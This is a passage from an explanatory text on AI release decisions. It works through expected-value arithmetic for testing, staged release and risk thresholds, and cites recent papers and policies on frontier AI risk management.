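William Nordhaus replied that the unlimited result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who valued consumption this way would pay almost anything to reduce a tiny chance of ruin, such as from an asteroid, but people don't do this. Nordhaus also found that catastrophe in his climate model required several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to respond as the danger became clear.

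Nordhaus's reply is convincing against the unlimited result, but the expected total still depends on extreme assumptions. An analyst can test how much these matter by changing the cap on severity, as with the Pareto distribution. The expected total is a useful guide if every plausible cap leads to the same decision. Otherwise, the developer's decision depends on which cap is chosen. The argument that governments would respond in time is also weaker for a disaster that unfolds in days instead of decades.

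### Testing before release

So far the developer has had to choose between releasing and withholding. Suppose the release is still worth 50 units and the probability of 1,000 units of harm is 10%. There is now a third option, a perfect test:

- Release without testing: 50 − 10% × 1,000 = −50
- Withhold: 0
- Test, and release only if the model is safe: 90% × 50 = 45

Without the test, the best choice is to withhold. The test is therefore worth up to 45 units, including the cost of any delay.

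Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If the developer releases whatever passes, the expected value is

- safe models that pass: 90% × 90% × 50 = 40.5
- dangerous models that pass: 10% × 20% × (50 − 1,000) = −19

The total is 21.5 units, less than half the value of the perfect test. If the test caught only half of dangerous models, the total would be −7, and the developer should withhold the model whether it passed or failed. The test would then have no value for this decision. The test has value only if it catches more than about 57% of dangerous models.

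The value of a test also depends on how likely the harm is beforehand. At a 1% probability of harm, releasing without testing is worth 40 units and running a perfect test first is worth 49.5, so the test adds only 9.5. A perfect test adds the most, 47.5 units, when the probability of harm is 5%, the point at which releasing and withholding are equally good without a test.

### Releasing in stages

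A staged release is a test with real users. Suppose the developer first gives the model to 5% of users and withdraws it if it proves dangerous. If benefit and harm are both proportional to use, and the trial always reveals a dangerous model, the expected value is

90% × 50 + 10% × 5% × (50 − 1,000) = 40.25

This is nearly as good as the perfect test. If the trial catches only 80% of dangerous models and the rest go on to full release, the value falls to 22.2.

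Staging is worth much less if the harm is irreversible or doesn't depend on the number of users. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. If one malicious user among the first 5% could cause all 1,000 units of harm, the staged release is worth about −55. This is slightly worse than releasing to everyone at once, because the developer withdraws the model after the harm and loses most of the benefit.

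The trial also has to be large enough to detect the harm. If a dangerous model causes harm once in a million conversations, the developer needs a trial of about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, by the rule of three.

### Thresholds for AI risk

Developers could make these decisions more consistent by stating in advance how much risk they would accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as helping an amateur with a dangerous procedure. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given amount of harm. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage.

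Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer to the harm people want to avoid, but estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to enforce them strictly. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds, with risk estimates as one input.

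Later proposals mostly keep this division. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as signals that a model needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts more weight on numbers and recommends estimating both likelihood and impact, with a margin of safety for errors.

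Experts see the same difficulty. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts. They generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a limit. They also generally agreed that companies should not set thresholds alone and that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes.

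An OECD article also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against the analogy with aviation, which limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. It reports that participants in its discussions saw difficulties in setting similar limits for AI. HSE's criterion is also hard to transfer, because it is for one industrial site and a widely used AI model could bring benefits and risks to the whole world. Extended with a slope of 1, the criterion would allow an accident with 10,000 deaths once in a million years. Righetti's scenario adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic of at least that size, which is 9,000 times the limit. Somebody would have to decide how much more risk an AI model's wider reach justifies.

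Existing rules often set a threshold for severity but not for frequency. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). HSE also uses 50 deaths but adds a frequency, so an analyst can calculate whether a site passes.

Companies' own policies can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. One of the developer's thresholds refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but gives no amount. Under the assessment's criteria, a company should state a maximum level of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity. The assessment notes that the company will operate with some tolerance whether or not it writes one down.

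The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to estimate systemic risks and to model how they could lead to harm. It calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the Code's safety margin has to cover the possibility that a model improves after the assessment, that tests fail to bring out its full abilities, or that users get around the safeguards. They find that companies often leave out such margins and still rely on capability thresholds.

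If a developer tolerates a 1% risk and uses a tenfold margin, its risk estimate has to be below 0.1%. That margin would have been too small for OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of about 20.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these methods assume that analysts can list what might go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is possible for the most advanced AI. Someone assessing a new drug may not know how often it damages the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it. Many possible harms from AI have neither happened nor been imagined. Probabilities then lose much of their meaning, because there is no complete set of outcomes to assign them to. Estimating average severity also requires some idea of what the catastrophes would be.

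A related problem, raised by Jackson and colleagues, is that engineers can usually specify how a reactor or an aircraft might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in new ways. Ziosi and colleagues add that a numerical score can create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare very different risks.

Carpenter and colleagues still want numerical estimates. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from an invented attack in Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. Repeating the process would move some harms from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed". It could also reduce some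 fears, because writing out every step may show that a scenario is implausible.

Others give more general reasons to prefer a rough number to none. Paté-Cornell argues that adjectives such as "small" don't allow a rational comparison of risks, and that a decision to ignore a rare disaster should at least be explicit. Jackson and colleagues think building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals assumptions and gaps in the evidence. When some experts considered nuclear risks too uncertain to quantify for the public, HSE answered that many people were worried about these risks and ought to have an accurate account of them.

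A decision to release a model implies a judgment about the probability of harm, even if nobody calculates it. A developer who releases a model worth 50 units that might do 1,000 units of harm is acting as if the probability of harm were below 5%. Stating this figure lets other people challenge it, though it doesn't make the figure well founded.

An analyst can deal with unlisted outcomes in the same way, by asking how likely they would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the benefit is 50 units and the listed harms have an expected total of 20, which leaves a margin of 30. An unlisted disaster of a million units would cancel that margin if its probability were 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. If the developer has no good argument that the probability is lower, the list of known harms is not enough to justify a release. But if a staged release would limit any unlisted harm to 100 units,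 the probability of that harm would have to exceed 30% to change the decision, which makes the expected total a much safer guide.
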